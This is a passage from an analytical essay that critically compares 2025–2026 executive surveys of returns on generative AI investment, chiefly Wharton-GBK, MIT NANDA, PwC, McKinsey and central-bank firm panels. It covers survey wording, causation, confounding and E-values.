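Most of the nine items on the list concern staff, activity or efficiency, and none mentions revenue growth. A company could count extra sales under profit, or under business targets if it had a sales target, but the answers don't show how many companies did.

Some of the measures are odd ways to judge a return. Hours spent using an AI tool show only that people use it, and a bad tool would score higher if it took twice as long to give a usable answer. Retention of new employees depends on pay, managers and the job market as well as on AI. The list makes more sense given the answers to the survey's budget question, in which training, hiring and consultants together made up 44% of spending on generative AI. The team seems to have chosen a measure for each kind of spending, which would explain why so many measures are about staff and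 none are about customers.

The survey's press release, Wharton Human-AI Research's *82% of Enterprise Leaders Now Use Generative AI Weekly*, reports that 72% of leaders' organisations track metrics tied to profitability, throughput or productivity. That figure comes from the question about formal measurement. On the list of measures, each of those three was chosen by fewer than half of the respondents.

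About 344 people, or 43% of the whole sample, said that their organisation tracked the profit or loss from generative AI, while 74% reported a positive return. So at least 31% of all respondents reported a positive return without saying that their organisation tracked profit or loss. Some of them may have had other good evidence, but others were probably giving a general impression, as the question invited them to do.

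When Korst and Puntoni asked about the effects of generative AI, 87% of vice presidents and above and 80% of managers and directors agreed that it helped increase revenue. Slightly fewer (85% and 78%) agreed that it helped cut costs. These answers are opinions, and the survey did not ask whether anyone had measured the revenue. When respondents said what benefits they wanted from AI, employee efficiency and productivity came first for the third year running, and better sales and marketing came seventh.

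The 2025 survey therefore has no result comparable to the 2026 headline finding. Korst and his colleagues could try to construct one by using profit or business targets as a stand-in for growth, but the companies that used either measure would include many that were only watching costs. So we can't tell whether departments that measured growth were already more satisfied in 2025.

### The fall from 35% to 28%

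The share giving the top answer fell from 35% in 2025 to 28% among leaders in 2026, according to Business Wire. Over the same period, the share reporting any positive return rose from 74% to 80%, so the share giving a milder positive answer rose from 39% to 52%. Taken literally, these answers mean that more companies were getting a positive return from AI, but fewer were getting a large one.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 7-point fall, which is outside the 95% margin of error if the 2026 survey included more than about 200 leaders, as it probably did. But the two surveys differ in several ways, any of which could have changed the figures even if companies' returns stayed the same.

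The wording of the top answer may have changed from "significantly positive" in 2025 to "strongly positive", the phrase used in the 2026 release. Some people would call a modest but real return significant but not strong. A change in the explanation attached to the answer could matter even more. If it no longer mentioned major operational improvements, companies like the insurer above would move from the top answer to a milder one, which would lower the share reporting strong returns without changing the total share reporting positive returns.

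The 2025 question was also about generative AI "initiatives", while the 2026 results refer to "AI investments". The newer phrase emphasizes the money spent and may include older kinds of AI with different returns.

A change in the mix of ranks could explain some of the fall, but not all of it. If vice presidents and above had made up 25% of the 2025 sample instead of 46%, the share giving the top answer would have been about 31.5%. For that share to drop to 28%, vice presidents and above would have had to make up only about 6% of the sample. A larger share of managers would also have lowered the total of positive answers, but that total rose.

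Some respondents in 2025 said it was too early to tell. If most of them had settled on a mildly positive answer by 2026, the share reporting positive returns would have risen to about 80%, much as it did. But the 2026 percentages may exclude undecided respondents. In that case, the right comparison is with the 2025 respondents who gave a verdict, of whom 86% reported positive returns and 41% reported significantly positive returns. Both shares would then have fallen by 2026, with the share reporting significantly positive returns down 13 points.

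The fall could still be real. In 2025, 88% of respondents expected their generative AI budgets to grow over the next year, and a larger budget lowers ROI unless the gains keep up. If the department in the earlier example, with its ROI of 30%, raised its spending from $100,000 to $120,000 and its gain rose from $130,000 to $140,000, its ROI would drop to about 17%, even though the AI brought in more than before. Managers may also have become harder to impress as the tools became familiar.

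Korst and Puntoni warned in 2025 that they had revised some questions and answer options since the earlier surveys, and that some results could not be compared across years. The fall in the survey's results should likewise not be treated as a fall in returns until someone has compared the two questionnaires.

In 2026, 35% of departments that measured growth reported strong returns, the same share as among all respondents in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, but if the questions were equivalent, the growth group did about as well as the previous year's average, and the unusual result would be that only 13% of the efficiency-only group reported strong returns.

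### The dispute with MIT NANDA

Before the 2025 results came out, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) had already reported a much gloomier finding, that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. MIT NANDA is a project at the MIT Media Lab that works on networks of AI agents. University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, a list of research on the subject, dates the report to July 2025 and attributes it to Aditya Challapally and three colleagues. The press covered it in August, with headlines such as Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025).

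The Wharton-GBK fieldwork ended on 11 July, before the 95% figure became news, so the survey can't have been planned as a rebuttal, although some coverage later treated its results as one. The two figures are still very far apart, because the Wharton-GBK respondents who reported a neutral or negative return or said it was too early to tell add up to only 24%.

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. MIT NANDA separated general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from AI systems that a company builds or buys for a particular task. It found that over 80% of organisations had explored or tried the general tools and nearly 40% had deployed them, but concluded that these tools mostly helped individuals work faster and did little for profit. It also reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated a task-specific system, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production.

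The 95% counts every organisation that did not reach production, which makes it a strange measure of failure. It includes the 40% that had never evaluated such a system and another 40% that had evaluated one without starting a pilot. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter reached production (5% out of 20%). That is still a poor record, but the 25% is more useful than the 5% to a company deciding whether to start a pilot.

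MIT NANDA also switched between shares of different things. It reports in one place that 95% of organisations get no return, in another that 5% of pilots earn millions, and in a third that 95% of "enterprise AI solutions" fail. If one of an organisation's ten pilots were very profitable, the organisation would count as a success even though most of its pilots would count as failures. Fortune (2025) was more careful than most and applied the 95% to "formal AI investments". It noted that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts, while only 40% of the companies had an official subscription.

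The same company could easily do well in one study and badly in the other. For example, a firm's 2,000 office staff might each save an hour a week with a chatbot, while nobody leaves, sales don't change, and a custom system for checking contracts never gets past its pilot. A vice president there could reasonably report a major operational improvement to Korst and Puntoni, but MIT NANDA would find no effect on profit and no custom system in use.

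MIT NANDA and the Wharton-GBK survey both relied on people's accounts, although Korst said, roughly, that MIT NANDA measured money while the survey measured opinions. MIT NANDA counted a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives "remarked" that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity, profit or both. A productivity gain alone could therefore qualify, despite the summary's emphasis on profit. The MIT NANDA report describes its figures as "directionally accurate" and based on individual interviews, not on official company reporting.

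The sample was also small. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, lists the evidence as more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. If the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations, it means two or three of them. Conference visitors and publicly announced projects are not a random sample. MIT NANDA also stood to gain from its diagnosis, much as GBK does from the growth finding. It blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't learn or remember and recommended agents with lasting memory, which is close to its own field of work.

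The Wharton-GBK survey has the larger sample and the clearer method, but its question about internal conversations can't show that AI made money. Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that readers should take the survey "with a pinch of salt" because it relies on self-reporting. He also said that it gives a very good sense of "the vibe", and that the vibe was good. That fairly describes what the 74% measures. The 95% figure is weaker because its meaning changes from one passage to the next, so it shouldn't be used to correct the 74%.

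Apart from their headline findings, the studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Both found technology companies ahead, retailers behind, and the largest companies slower. In MIT NANDA's interviews, the best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to get from a pilot to full use, while large enterprises took nine months or more. That fits the large share of "too early to tell" answers from big companies in the Wharton-GBK survey.

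MIT NANDA's findings on growth and efficiency, however, came close to contradicting the later Wharton-GBK headline. MIT NANDA asked executives to divide an imaginary 100 dollars of AI spending among departments, and sales and marketing received about 50% or 70%, depending on the passage of the report. Yet it found that automating back-office work often brought a better return, partly by reducing what companies paid to outside agencies and contractors. Its explanation was that sales results are easy to attribute and show to a board, while gains in legal, purchasing or finance are harder to demonstrate. One head of purchasing asked how to justify a tool that made the team faster but didn't directly increase revenue or reduce measurable costs. If that explanation is right, departments that measure growth may report stronger returns partly because their successes are easier to see.

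## Whether measuring growth causes stronger returns

If sales successes are easier to see, a department could report better returns by changing what it counts, without earning more. But a new measure could also increase the department's earnings, and a manager who switches from counting hours to counting customers because of the survey presumably hopes it will.

### How a measure could raise returns

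Measuring growth could raise returns most directly by changing which projects a company chooses. Suppose a hotel chain's customer service department can afford one of two AI projects, each costing 100,000 dollars. The first drafts refund letters and saves 3,000 hours of staff time, worth 120,000 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. The second suggests room upgrades to guests and brings in 250,000 dollars of profit before the cost of the AI, but saves no time. A manager who counts only hours will pick the letters, for an ROI of 20% at best, while one who counts sales will pick the upgrades, for an ROI of 150%.

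An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that most companies choose in the first way, looking for places where AI can reduce labour, automate existing work or pay for itself quickly. Schatsky (2026), in *The AI Value Levers*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, found a similar pattern in interviews with executives about 22 uses of generative AI. In 91% of those uses, the AI took over tasks that employees used to do. Schatsky found the executives through professional contacts, so the 91% isn't an estimate for companies in general. One reason may be that the finance executives on the committees that approve technology spending tend to want a case based at least partly on savings.

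This argument for measuring growth works only if the growth projects are better. They may be, because a department can't save more than it costs to run, while sales have no such limit. McKinsey Quarterly adds that productivity advantages erode as more companies adopt AI, whereas new products and services can lead to growth. But competitors can copy new products too, and many new products fail. If the hotel's guests had ignored the upgrades, the manager who counted sales would have picked the worse project.

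A measure may also affect how hard people try. Korst's remark about rallying the troops is relevant because staff who help an AI project save hours may suspect that the savings will come from their own jobs. Wharton Executive Education's *Your AI Investment Isn't Paying Off Yet. Here's Why* (2026) describes a session Korst taught on the human side of AI in a Wharton course for executives. He told the participants that "the rest is irrelevant" if the right people don't adopt the technology and act on it.

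Finally, a growth measure can reveal gains that a count of hours misses. Schatsky describes a professional services firm that uses AI to value assets its clients may want to sell, which now takes a day or two instead of two weeks. The faster valuation brings in little money directly, but it makes the firm more likely to win the lucrative work on the sale. Suppose the AI costs $100,000 a year, saves time worth $60,000 and wins one extra contract with a profit of $200,000. A department that counts only hours will calculate an ROI of minus 40%, while one that also counts contracts will calculate 160%.

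The firm earns the same amount in both cases, so at first the better measure only makes the report more accurate. The measure could raise earnings later, because a department that sees a 160% return will probably expand the project and one that sees minus 40% may cancel it. Tambe made a similar point about the 2025 results when he said that "the vibe affects investment", according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

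In his teaching, Korst also distinguishes "bringing AI to work", which means using it for email, summaries and routine tasks, from "putting AI to work", which means rethinking how a company develops products, sells them and supports its customers. By his account, a department that started tracking revenue without changing how it works would gain little. Tracking revenue would help only if it led managers to redesign the work, and managers already determined to do that might well have tracked revenue anyway.

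The partners aren't consistent about cause. The press release says that returns "depend on" how companies measure value, but Knowledge at Wharton introduces the project as a study of three "markers" of an adaptive organisation: proving value, transforming workflows and aligning the organisation. A marker can be a sign of success without causing it, and the published figures show only an association.

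### When success comes first

Suppose a bank's small-business lending department buys AI to read loan applications, and at first it counts only the hours saved. Decisions that used to take five days now take one, and more applicants accept the bank's offer. Because the number of new loans looks good, the head of the department adds it to the monthly report. The department would then appear in the survey as one that measures growth and has strong returns, even though it was measuring only efficiency when those returns came.

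We can estimate how common such cases would have to be to explain the whole gap. If every leader's department belongs to one of the two groups, as in the earlier calculation, about 85% of the departments with strong returns measure growth, compared with 62% of the rest. This difference looks smaller than 35% against 13%, but it comes from the same answers. If 62% of departments had measured growth from the start, whatever their returns, about six in ten of the successful departments that measured only efficiency would have had to add a growth measure after succeeding to bring the share to 85%. That is a large share, but people with good news have a reason to report it. Reverse causation could plausibly explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

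Companies that were already growing may also be more likely to measure growth. BCG (2026) found that the leading 6% of companies in AI adoption create value mainly through growth, and that their workforces grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the median company's between 2022 and 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so at least some of these companies were probably expanding before generative AI could have helped them much.

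### Departments that sell

A software company's sales team might use AI to write proposals while its payroll department uses it to check timesheets. The sales team has always judged its results by revenue, which payroll doesn't generate. If AI is more useful for selling than for payroll, departments that measure growth will report stronger returns, but payroll would gain nothing by adopting the sales team's measure.

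A department's type plausibly affects what it measures. Korst told Davis that support functions probably want tools that raise productivity. There is less reason to believe that departments that sell gain more from AI. Korst also said that marketing leaders had been among the slowest adopters in three years of surveys, while technology and engineering teams had made heavy use of coding agents and purchasing departments were among the top adopters. Adoption isn't the same as return, but if AI had been producing much higher returns in marketing than elsewhere, marketing leaders would probably have been keener to use it.

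Korst and his colleagues could probably check this with the data they have by comparing marketing departments that count new customers with marketing departments that count only hours. If the gap were still about 22 points, the difference between selling and support work couldn't explain it.

### Experience with AI

In its first year with AI, an insurer's claims department may be able to measure only hours. Its customers renew their policies once a year, so nobody can yet tell whether handling claims faster persuades more of them to stay. By the third year, the department has renewal figures, has dropped its weakest projects and has taught its staff which tasks the AI does badly. The extra time is why it now measures growth and also why it reports strong returns.

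Evidence from chief executives fits this explanation. Oliver Wyman Forum's *How AI Leaders Are Taking Flight* reports that chief executives of companies leading in AI are seven times more likely than others to say it is not too early to assess ROI. A third of these leading companies also report that more than 20% of their revenue comes from products and services that use AI. The wide gap in the Wharton-GBK survey between companies with one approved platform and those still experimenting also suggests that experience matters a lot.

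Good management could have the same effect as experience. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) describes high performers as companies that pursue growth or innovation alongside efficiency, redesign their workflows, and back the work with committed leaders and operational rigour. A company that does all of this could do well even if one of the practices were useless, and a survey of that practice alone would make it appear to work.

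Experience with AI and good management are probably the most serious alternative explanations for the stronger returns, because neither requires anyone to have exaggerated or to have changed measures after a success. Comparing departments that began using AI in the same year would control for much of the difference in experience. Good management is harder to control for, since a survey can't easily measure it.

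### Two answers from one person

In the survey, the same person reports how a department measures AI and how well AI is doing. Two managers might use the same AI in a marketing department that tracks both new customers and hours saved. One is enthusiastic about AI, remembers the presentation on new customers and chooses the top answer for returns. The other has spent months correcting the AI's mistakes, remembers only the spreadsheet of hours and chooses a lower answer. The survey would put the first manager in the growth group and the second in the efficiency-only group.

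This is same-respondent bias, in which one person's attitude affects both answers and creates a link between them. Errors in the same direction on both questions widen the gap between the two groups, whereas ticking the wrong measure at random usually narrows it by making the groups more alike.

Davis pointed out that 72% of respondents in the 2025 survey said their organisations measured ROI, but only 21% of travel managers in a separate survey said they formally measured it in their travel programmes. Korst hypothesised that the higher people are in an organisation, the more likely they are to say that they are measuring returns and that the returns are positive.

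A related problem is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression leads people to rate each part highly. Suppose a chipmaker has record sales because of a worldwide shortage. One of its directors may report that the company's AI is paying off, that its training is excellent and that it measures the right things, without having looked closely at any of them. After a bad year, the same director might rate all three lower, even if the AI and how the company measures it had not changed.

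The closest evidence for a halo comes from Puntoni, who told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that senior leaders are often more positive about generative AI than middle managers "across several questions, several indicators" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Wait, Are 74% Of Businesses Actually Seeing An ROI From Generative AI?*). A halo would produce this pattern, but so would benefits that senior leaders can see and middle managers can't. Differences in rank could explain only a few points of the 2026 gap, but a halo could also affect people of the same rank.

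A survey could test whether respondents rate AI more highly because they like their company by also asking about something AI can't have affected, such as the company's parking. If the growth group also rated the parking more highly, at least part of its enthusiasm for AI would come from its enthusiasm for the company.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Experience, good management and the type of department are all possible confounders, meaning third factors that affect both the choice of measure and the returns. It is possible to work out how strong a confounder would have to be to produce the whole result by itself. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a measure for this called the E-value. The formula, in which RR is the ratio between the two groups, is

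$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

For the Wharton-GBK result, RR is 35 divided by 13, or 2.69, which gives

$$2.69 + \sqrt{2.69 \times 1.69} \approx 4.8$$

Strong returns would have to be at least 4.8 times as common among departments with the confounder as among those without it, and the confounder would have to be at least 4.8 times as common in the growth group as in the efficiency-only group. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

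VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, and Ding, a statistician, use the example of a study in which infants fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants who were exclusively breastfed. Smoking could be a confounder, because mothers who smoke may be less likely to breastfeed and smoke may harm the infant's lungs. The E-value is about 7.2, which means that smoking would need to be linked to both formula feeding and these deaths, each with a risk ratio of about 7.2, to explain the whole difference.

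The E-value comes from a more general formula for the largest ratio that a confounder could create where the true effect is zero:

$$B = \frac{a \times b}{a + b - 1}$$

Here $a$ is the rate of strong returns among departments with the factor divided by the rate among departments without it, and $b$ is the share of the growth group that has the factor divided by the share of the comparison group that has it. For the factor to explain the whole result, $B$ must be at least 2.69. The table applies this formula to differences found in the Wharton-GBK surveys, to suggest how strong a real confounder might be.

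| A confounder as closely tied to strong returns as | Ratio for strong returns ($a$) | How much more common it must be in the growth group ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| One approved platform, compared with still experimenting (2026) | 5.6 | At least 4.3 times |
| A chief AI officer, compared with an existing executive (2026) | 2.4 | Can't explain the whole result |
| Technology and telecoms, compared with retail (2025) | 2.0 | Can't explain the whole result |
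| Vice presidents and above, compared with managers and directors (2025) | 1.7 | Can't explain the whole result |

The last three rows can't explain the whole result because $B$ is never larger than $a$. Even if every department in the growth group had a chief AI officer and no department in the efficiency-only group did, that difference could produce a ratio of only about 2.4.

An approved platform could explain the whole result, but only if it were much more common in the growth group than in the efficiency-only group. The table shows that any factor with a ratio of 5.6 would have to be at least 4.3 times as common, and the actual percentages require more. If every company either has an approved platform or is still experimenting, and strong returns occur in 50% of the former and 9% of the latter, then about 63% of the growth group must have a platform to produce its 35% rate of strong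 returns. The same calculation gives about 10% for the efficiency-only group, where the rate is 13%. The platform would then be more than six times as common in the growth group. This calculation assumes that "stronger ROI" in the platform comparison means the top answer, but the published wording doesn't specify this.

Platform approval may be partly a result of measuring growth, as well as a confounder. If a company approved a department's AI tool because of the department's sales figures, measuring growth raised returns partly through the platform, and controlling for the platform would hide that part of the effect.

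The E-value therefore rules out a single modest difference, such as one in rank or industry, as the explanation for the entire ratio. It doesn't rule out a combination of differences like the one McKinsey describes, because the formula's "confounder" can be several factors acting together. A weaker confounder could also explain part of the ratio. If it had a ratio of 3.0 for both links, the true effect could be as low as 1.5 rather than 2.7, and growth measures would help much less than the headline suggests.

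VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the margin of error closest to no effect, and *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) repeats this advice. With the group sizes assumed earlier, the lower limit was a ratio of 1.8 for groups of 400 and 200, which gives an E-value of about 3.0, and 1.3 for groups of 100 and 50, which gives about 1.9. In the smaller case, a confounder with links no stronger than the difference between companies with and without a chief AI officer could weaken the result enough that chance might explain the rest.

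VanderWeele and Ding write that ratios of two or three occur in biomedical and social research but are not particularly common. Ratios that large seem more common in this survey, where the two other headline comparisons have ratios of 2.4 and 5.6. The infant study had also already adjusted for family income, the mother's education and several other factors. Wharton and GBK mention no adjustments in their published highlights, so the hidden confounder could include ordinary differences between the two groups.

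Above all, the E-value doesn't address reverse causation or biased answers. Either could create the link without a third factor, as in the examples of the bank that began counting loans after its success and the furniture maker's two managers. VanderWeele and Ding warn that the E-value doesn't assess measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting, all of which are real possibilities here. The E-value of 4.8 is therefore reassuring only about unmeasured confounding.

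### Tests that would decide the matter

The best test would assign measures to departments at random. A group of large companies could give half of the departments that are about to start using AI two efficiency measures. The other half would get one efficiency measure and one growth measure, to keep the number of measures equal. Both halves would have the same budgets, tools and training. The experiment would have to exclude departments with no influence on sales, such as payroll.

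Random assignment would deal with reverse causation, because the measure would come before any success. It would also spread experience, good management and optimism evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences. The companies' finance teams would need to calculate ROI the same way for every department, counting both savings and added profit. If each department were judged by its own measures, the growth group might show a higher ROI only because it could count more kinds of gain.

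If the true difference were as large as the survey's, about 60 departments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true shares were 28% and 20%, the experiment would need about 450 in each group for the same chance. That would be expensive but plausible, since researchers at INSEAD and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard have already tracked hundreds of organisations in a field experiment on AI and company performance. A growth measure can take a year or more to affect which projects a department chooses, so a three-month trial would probably miss the main benefit.

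Without running an experiment, researchers could follow the same departments for several years and compare those that change their measures with those that don't. Suppose average ROI rises from 10% to 18% in departments that add a growth measure, and from 10% to 15% in similar departments that keep their old measures. The new measure might account for the extra 3 points. If the improvement began before the change, as at the bank, success probably led to the new measure.

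Departments that change their measures may have a new manager who changes other things too, so this test is weaker than an experiment. The most useful cases would be companies whose head office ordered every department to adopt a growth measure on the same date, because no department would have made the change in response to its own success.

A third test would check survey answers against company accounts. Researchers could take the cost of AI from invoices, take wages and sales from the company's records, and ask someone in finance, instead of the department's manager, how the department measures its AI. If the managers' answers still showed a ratio of nearly three but the accounts showed no difference, the gap in the survey would mostly reflect perception. This check would be useful because people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hurts. Platformer reports that experienced programmers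 in a 2025 trial took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

Company accounts alone can't show whether measuring growth causes stronger returns, since a well-managed department may both measure growth and earn more. It is also hard to attribute earnings to a single department, because marketing, sales and product teams can all claim the same new customer. But if the growth measure were assigned at random, accounts would show whether it changes what a company earns or only what its managers report.

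As an inexpensive first step, Wharton and GBK could use the 2027 survey to ask when each department began using AI, adopted each of its measures, and first saw strong returns. People would remember these dates imperfectly, but if most of the successful departments had added their growth measures only after the returns arrived, companies would have little reason to copy those measures.

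## What other surveys of executives found in 2026

The consulting firms PwC and McKinsey also found in 2026 that the companies doing best with AI tend to use it for growth. But economists working with three central banks and an Australian university found that about nine in ten companies had seen no effect from AI on their productivity. That seems hard to reconcile with the 80% of leaders in the Wharton-GBK survey who report positive returns.

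### PwC's leading fifth

For its AI Performance study, PwC (2026) interviewed 1,217 senior executives, mostly at large listed companies, across 25 sectors. It asked what revenue and efficiency gains they were seeing from AI and how they were using it. According to the press release of 15 April, 20% of organisations capture 74% of AI's economic value. The leading companies are two to three times more likely to use AI to find and pursue growth opportunities while reinventing their business models, and twice as likely to redesign their workflows around it.

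The value figure, like the Wharton-GBK returns, is based on what executives said. But asking about revenue and efficiency gains makes people think about particular results, so their answers are probably a little more reliable than a general judgment of returns.

Taken at face value, the average company in the top fifth gets about 11 times as much value from AI as the average company in the rest. Much of that gap could come from company size, depending on how PwC added up the value. Suppose ten companies each gain 1% of their revenue from AI, and two have revenue of $50 billion each while the other eight have $4.4 billion each. The two large companies then get 74% of the total gain, even though they are no better at AI than the others. If PwC scaled the gains to each company's revenue, size doesn't explain the gap and the leaders really are well ahead. Industry could also distort the comparison,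 because a software company has more uses for AI than a cement maker. Only a comparison within sectors would remove that distortion.

The growth finding is also partly circular. PwC asked about both revenue and efficiency gains, so a company that uses AI both to win customers and to save time has two ways to qualify as a leader, while a company that uses it only to save time has one. Even if both kinds of project succeeded equally often, companies that pursue growth would be more likely to be among the leaders.

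PwC advises companies on AI and could gain clients by warning that a few competitors are "pulling sharply ahead." One round of interviews can show that a gap exists, but not that it is widening.

### McKinsey's profit figure

McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted their answers by each country's share of the world economy. The survey was open to all ranks, but 72% of the roughly 1,490 people who answered a question about their own use of AI were top executives or senior managers. Only 36% of all respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the sample includes many companies smaller than those the Wharton-GBK surveys usually cover.

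Thirty-seven percent of McKinsey's respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of operating profit, to AI. In the Fortune article *The companies getting the most from AI*, Estrada (2026) describes this as the share seeing a "meaningful" effect on EBIT. That overstates the result, because the 37% would include a company where AI added a tenth of a percent to profit.

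The figure has hardly changed since 2025, although the share of AI-using organisations that are scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. The trend is more reliable than the rise in positive returns between the 2025 and 2026 Wharton-GBK surveys, because 552 people answered McKinsey's survey in both years and their answers matched those of the whole sample.

Individuals report far more benefit than companies do. Among respondents who use AI in their jobs, 80% say it has improved their productivity and about half say it helps them make better decisions. Saved hours don't raise profit by themselves, and the company also has to pay for the AI. One respondent in five says operating costs are already limiting their organisation's use of it.

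Many respondents report financial gains from AI in individual departments. Among those whose organisations use AI in marketing and sales, 37% say that it raised revenue there over the past year, though most of them put the rise at 5% or less. In supply chain management, 41% report lower costs. Some respondents saw financial results in particular functions but no effect on company-wide profit, which is possible because most departments are a small part of a company. If AI cuts a purchasing team's running costs by 5%, and the team accounts for 2% of the company's costs, total costs fall by 0.1%. The team's manager could then accurately report a strong return in Wharton's survey while the finance director accurately reports no effect on profit in McKinsey's.

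McKinsey defines "high performers" as respondents who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and say that their organisation has seen "significant" value from it. They make up about 6% of the sample, or 92 people. About 80% of both high performers and other respondents say that their organisations use AI to pursue efficiency. High performers are more likely to name growth and innovation, with between 65% and 74% citing each aim, compared with just under half of the others.

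These percentages start with successful companies and look back at their aims, while Wharton and GBK started with what departments measured and looked at their returns. It is possible to turn McKinsey's figures round. If 70% of the 92 high performers pursue growth, along with 48% of the 1,429 others, then high performers make up about 8.6% of the respondents whose organisations pursue growth and 3.6% of the rest:

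$$\frac{64}{64 + 686} \approx 8.6\% \qquad \frac{28}{28 + 743} \approx 3.6\%$$

The ratio is about 2.4, but the highest and lowest percentages McKinsey gives for growth and innovation allow anything from 1.9 to 3.0. That range doesn't account for chance variation in a group of 92. The Wharton-GBK ratio of 2.7 falls inside it, so the link between growth and good results is probably not a quirk of one sample. The link also isn't circular in the way PwC's is, because savings and extra sales both count towards profit. But over 90% of the respondents whose organisations pursue growth are not high performers.

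The same calculation gives a much larger ratio for fundamentally redesigning workflows. Nearly three-quarters of high performers say they have done this, compared with a quarter of the others. Respondents whose organisations have done it are about seven times as likely to be high performers. High performers are also twice as likely to have defined processes for measuring what AI achieves, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on it. Good management may therefore explain some of the advantage of pursuing growth, as it may in the Wharton-GBK survey.

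Two of the report's four authors lead QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business. The report concludes that the companies likely to profit are those that transform themselves instead of just adopting tools, and QuantumBlack sells help with such transformations. The flat 37% suggests that companies need help with AI, though it is not an obvious advertisement for the technology itself.

### The executives who saw no effect

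*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers added the same questions about AI to existing business panels.

| Country | Organiser of the panel | No effect on productivity in the past three years | Average gain expected in the next three years |
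|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | Bank of England | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | Deutsche Bundesbank | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | Macquarie University | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | | 89% | 1.4% |

The survey's great strength is its sampling. In the United States and Britain, the organisers choose firms to represent the economy, telephone them to confirm who the executive is, and pay nothing for the answers. *Firm Data on AI* cites research in which up to 80% of respondents to some paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors. Unpaid respondents have no financial reason to pose as executives. Sales and employment figures from the American and British panels have also tracked national statistics for about ten years.

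A British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford research programme funded the work. None of these funders sells AI consulting, although at least one of the economists disclosed other relationships that may be relevant.

Executives reported how AI had affected their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, by choosing one of five answers: a large increase (more than 5%), a small increase, no effect, a small decrease or a large decrease. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over three years. Only 11% of firms reported any effect, so the average among those firms was about 2.6%. More than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment.

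The same executives were much more hopeful about the next three years, when 25% expected a small rise in productivity and 12% a large one. The forecast of 1.4% comes mostly from the second group:

$$0.25 \times 2.5\% + 0.12 \times 7.5\% \approx 1.5\%$$

The few firms that expected a decrease bring this down to 1.4%. The forecast would be about 1.7% if "large" meant 10% on average, and about 1.1% if it meant barely more than 5%. All three forecasts would be less than 0.6% a year.

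These executives usually forecast their own sales and staff numbers well, but they may be worse at forecasting the effects of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year, but a year later only 14% said it had. The tools have improved a lot since January 2026, though, so past disappointments are a poor guide to how large future gains will be.

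### Why the answers are so different

The results differ partly because the surveys covered companies of different sizes. The 2025 Wharton-GBK sample came from companies with more than 1,000 employees, according to Knowledge at Wharton, while the German panel is open to firms with a single employee. Larger firms are more likely to use AI and expect more from it.

But firms that don't use AI can't fully explain the result. Across the four countries, 69% of firms use it. Even if the other 31% all reported no effect on productivity, the remaining 58 points of the 89% would have to come from users, so at least about 84% of users reported no effect. Firm size is unlikely to explain everything either. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of the largest listed American companies, found that those with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016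 and 2025.

The difference in questions probably matters more. Wharton and GBK asked whether spending on AI had brought a return, while Yotzov and colleagues asked whether AI had changed sales per employee across the whole firm. A third survey shows how much the same person's answers can depend on the question.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, at about the same time. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. They then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get an implied change in productivity. If AI raised revenue by 2% and employment by 1%, for example, revenue per worker rose by about 1%.

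The executives reported an average productivity gain of 1.8% when asked directly, but their answers about revenue and jobs implied only 0.6%. Between a quarter and a half reported higher productivity, but only between a tenth and a quarter gave answers on revenue and jobs that implied it. The lower range is much closer to the 9% of American firms with any effect, positive or negative, in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

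Baslandze and colleagues think much of the difference is due to a delay, since faster work and better quality may take time to produce sales. The executives' forecasts are consistent with this, because the implied gain they expect for 2026 is 1.8%, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. But executives who overestimate what AI has done may also overestimate what it will do, so only the actual 2026 figures can show whether the explanation is right.

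The finance executives' responses also give some support to the growth finding. The implied gains were most closely linked to investing in AI to develop new or better products and to reach or serve customers more effectively, and less closely to investing in it to cut costs. However, the measure favours growth, because a company that uses AI to negotiate a cheaper electricity contract becomes more profitable without any change in revenue per worker.

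### How a good return can leave a company unchanged

Most companies still spend very little on AI compared with their revenue. In the survey of finance executives, the median company with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. A small investment can bring an excellent return without noticeably affecting the company.

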